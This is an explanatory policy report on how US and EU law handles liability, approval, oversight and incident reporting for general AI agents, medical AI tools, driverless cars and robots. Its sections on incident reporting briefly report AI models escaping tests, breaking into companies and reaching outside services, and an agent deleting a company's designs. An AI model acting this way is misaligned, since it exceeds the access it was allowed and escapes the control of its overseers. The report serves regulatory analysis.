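In the first version, he told a shopping agent to reorder his usual painkiller and it chose the wrong one. The sale binds him, and the pharmacy supplied what the order specified. In the United States, a claim against the agent's provider would face the liability cap and a dispute over whether the agent is a product. In the EU, the cap would not apply, and he could ask for the agent's logs. But the box was labelled ibuprofen, so a court might reduce his compensation for carelessness. If he had noticed and thrown the box away, he would have lost only its price, which the directive doesn't cover.

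In the second version, a clinical tool overlooked the warfarin in his record and his doctor accepted its suggestion. Competent doctors know about this interaction, so he has a strong malpractice claim, and the doctor's insurer or employer will probably pay. An American claim against the toolmaker is harder, since the company will argue that a trained professional stood between its software and the patient. Under the EU directive, he could recover full compensation from the company despite that argument if the tool was defective, and the company could then try to recover a share from the doctor.

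In the third case, he lives in a care home, and a robot brought him his neighbour's tablets. He trusted the delivery and had no label to read. The robot's maker is the natural defendant, and bringing one resident another's medicine looks like an obvious malfunction. If a separate company supplied the planning model and the error began in that model, that company may be liable too. The care home would share the blame if it had sent the robot on medicine rounds that the maker had ruled out. Whether the nurse on duty should answer for the harm depends on whether anyone gave her time to check what the robot was carrying.

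## What does the law require of each kind?

The law places the most requirements on AI in product categories that are already regulated, such as medical devices, cars and machines. A general agent, which falls into no such category, needs no approval before release in the United States or the European Union. An AI system that acts with little supervision rarely triggers a legal duty for that reason alone.

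The table compares the main rules. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful AI models.

| | General agent | Medical tool (US) | Driverless car (US) | Robot or other machine (EU, from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before release | No approval, though the EU makes developers of the most powerful models assess serious risks | FDA clearance or approval, unless the software is exempt | The maker certifies the car itself; some states also require a permit | The maker's own assessment, or an outside body's for some AI with a safety function |
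| Human oversight | No rule specific to agents | Depends on the intended use; exempt software must let a clinician check its basis | No federal rule; California requires a link to remote staff | Emergency stop, plus remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines |
| Incidents to report | Severe ones, from developers of the most powerful models | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Most crashes | Risks the maker discovers |
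| Who can order a halt | The AI Office, for models on the EU market; courts | The FDA | NHTSA, by recall; states, by suspending permits | National product-safety authorities |

### How the EU's AI Act sorts systems

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, scoring credit and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Annex I lists existing product laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

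This suits vertical and physical AI, which usually have a stated purpose and are already covered by product law. A scan reader is classed as high-risk through medical device law, which is listed in Annex I, and a tool that ranks CVs is classed as high-risk through Annex III. An inbox agent that files newsletters fits neither annex, but it could become high-risk if its owner had it rank emailed job applications.

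The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would classify a general system as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertising promoted the excluded use. The draft also clarifies how to classify complex or agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

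Read literally, the draft guidelines would make many general assistants high-risk, because few makers clearly exclude every use in Annex III. The easiest response is for makers to write better exclusions. A deployer who then used the assistant for hiring despite an exclusion would change its intended purpose and could take on the maker's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Management Solutions notes that consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026 and that a final version will follow.

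The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. If a maker lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. That exception could last years for a scan reader that rarely changes, but not for a product that gets a new model every few months.

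### What Article 14 means by human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

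The oversight the Act requires is mostly monitoring, with the power to interrupt the system. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, and the measures can vary with the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

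The list is sensible, but a maker could meet parts of it without making oversight effective. In the Pakistani trial, for example, trained doctors still scored lower when the advice was flawed. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require deployers to test their staff with planted errors. Halting in a safe state is also much harder for a humanoid robot than for a program that ranks CVs.

### What the 2026 amendment did to machinery

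Robots were going to fall under both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation, an overlap that Perlo and colleagues called confusing in 2025. The amendment largely removed it by moving machinery to Section B of Annex I, which also covers cars and aircraft. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must add them to the product law, and for machinery those additions must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation becomes the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so their makers will have to follow both the AI Act and medical device law, although the Commission can remove duplicated requirements.

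The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, includes some rules for AI. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and its maker must ensure that it can be corrected at all times. A supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to receive information remotely and stop the machine or send it to a safe position. An outside body must assess machines in which self-evolving AI based on machine learning performs a safety function.

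These rules fit a robot that moves crates along set routes. They are much harder to apply to a general-purpose humanoid, which is sold for tasks that nobody has defined in advance. The wording also leaves open to dispute whether a model that learned before sale, and no longer changes, counts as self-evolving. If a simple protective layer handles all the safety functions, the maker may not need an outside assessment of the AI. That gives makers a reason to keep the safety functions separate from the AI, but it could leave the planner that chooses the wrong tablets without an independent check.

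It is similarly unclear whether a care-home robot's planner is a "safety component" under the amendment's new definition. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers people or property. The first test excludes AI that only adds convenience or automation. The planner has no safety purpose, but its failure could put a resident in hospital, so it arguably qualifies under the second test.

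### Medical tools in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers three main routes to market. Most AI devices use 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

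Some software avoids all three. Under a 2016 law, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

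Software that reads scans fails the first condition, and a symptom checker for the public fails the third. A reference tool that shows doctors its sources may meet all four. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance and said it wouldn't enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

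The exemption relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that they don't do so reliably. Exempt software also falls outside the FDA's incident reporting, so its errors may leave no federal record.

Makers of regulated devices must generally report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred, which lets the FDA learn from near misses. If a company won't withdraw a dangerous device, the agency can order a recall.

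Updates are a problem for advance approval because a new version may behave differently from the one the regulator examined. A 2022 change in the law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan states what the company will change, how it will test each change and how it will handle the risks. For example, a company could retrain software that reads scans on images from new scanners without seeking new FDA approval, as long as the new version passed the agreed tests. Such a plan is much harder to write for a product built on another company's general model, because the product's maker doesn't control changes to that model.

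The FDA has no separate route for generative AI and judges it by its intended use, as it does other software. In November 2024, its advisers discussed what evidence such devices need, and a year later they discussed the same question for mental health tools. Autonomous tools can pass its review, as the system that checks eyes for diabetic retinopathy did in 2018. Utah's prescription AI reached patients through a state waiver instead of federal clearance.

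### Vehicles

In the US, carmakers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a car before sale. The standards cover things like brakes and airbags, but not how well software drives. NHTSA investigates defects after cars are sold and, if necessary, orders a recall.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes so that it can find defects in automated driving. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, a company must report within five days if its driverless car is in a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report most lesser crashes monthly. NHTSA therefore receives far more information than any regulator receives about agents, but only about crashes. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a report,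 which is one reason Austin's school district ended up documenting Waymo's violations.

States decide whether a driverless car may use their roads. California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, and a second agency licenses paid rides. The department can narrow or suspend a permit immediately, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Other states require much less.

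Many other countries approve vehicles before sale under United Nations rules. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, originally only in slow traffic and now at up to 130 kilometres an hour. In January 2026 a UN working party backed a broader regulation for automated driving and sent it to a vote planned for June. If it passes on schedule, it would take effect in early 2027. It would require makers to provide a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), undergo an audit of how they manage safety, and monitor the cars once they are on the road. The United States hasn't joined the 1958 agreement that governs these approvals, so the regulation would not bind it.

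### General agents

Most rules written specifically for agents are voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach, keep named people accountable, build in technical controls and tell users what they are responsible for. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and warns about automation bias. This advice is close to what the experiments on supervision support.

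In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It covers security, ways for different companies' agents to work together, and how a system can tell which agent is acting and on whose authority. NIST doesn't enforce its standards, though courts and customers may come to treat them as a measure of reasonable care.

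Some binding rules apply to agents. The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes transparency as the main new obligation to take effect on that date. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, such as loss of control. The AI Office supervises an agent if the same company, or group of companies, makes both the agent and its underlying model. Otherwise, a national authority usually supervises it.

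#### Does anyone receive reports of agent incidents?

No public body appears to receive mandatory reports specifically about AI agent incidents. The EU's AI Office comes closest, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to it without undue delay, and these can include an agent's actions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

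California has since added one. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the state gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. All three states define a reportable incident in essentially the same narrow way, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an agent has clearly met the definition. In California's law, for example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. No federal law clearly requires a report. After Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside lab's test, the public didn't learn of it for almost two months, when a newspaper asked about it.

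The EU's definition of a serious incident is also uncertain. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating Anthropic too. Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack met the legal definition, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious damage to property. Bastians and Herbosch, whom they cite, consider the attack reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), but warn that future incidents may not be. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

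In another incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, confirmed with the Commission that OpenAI filed no formal report, and noted that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines, but not for every kind of misbehaviour.

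Makers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Hunton says this duty starts in August 2026, but the amendment has since postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little effect before December 2027. Makers that fail to report can then face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

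Australia may go further after the Medicare breach. The government accepted a recommendation, quoted by Bot Mutiny, only to "consider" time-bound reporting, including of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) instead presents mandatory reporting as decided. If Australia adopts the recommendation's wording, the reporting rule would cover an agent's misconduct even when nobody is hurt.

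#### Who can stop an agent?

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It is unclear whether this covers models still in testing, where several of the worst incidents began. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports the Commission's view that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told her that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, so using these powers on unreleased models raises hard questions. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin added that a company can say it has switched to another model. He suggested regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

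The office also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### Are agents the least regulated of the three?

The law requires less proof and reporting from makers of agents than from makers of vertical or physical AI, but it does cover much of the harm agents do. In *Governing AI Agents*, Mohanty (2026) finds that companies are deploying agents faster than governance frameworks can keep up, but expects existing regulations to deal with many of the new risks.

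The reply that other laws already apply is strong but limited. If an inbox agent sends a client's medical history to a stranger, European privacy law generally gives the firm 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, just as if an employee had sent it. A company that uses an agent to mislead customers breaks consumer law, and a bank that lets an agent approve loans must still follow lending rules. The authorities that enforce these laws also have experience that the AI Office is only beginning to gain.

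But most of them apply only once something has gone wrong, and they mainly bind the deployer. They don't require anyone to show beforehand that the agent follows instructions reliably, and nobody has to tell a privacy regulator that an agent deleted a company's designs if no personal data was involved. The legal requirements differ most for testing. A company needs a permit to test a driverless car on a Californian street and the FDA's agreement to run a trial of a risky medical device, but it needs no comparable permit to test an agent that can reach the internet.

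The claim is also too broad, because the gap in the law depends more on how general a system is than on how autonomous it is. An agent that makes diagnoses from scans needs FDA authorisation, however independently it works. No US federal agency approves a household humanoid robot before sale, although its maker must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Regulators have the same difficulty with a robot that does whatever its owner asks as with a general software agent, because neither has a single task they can test it on.
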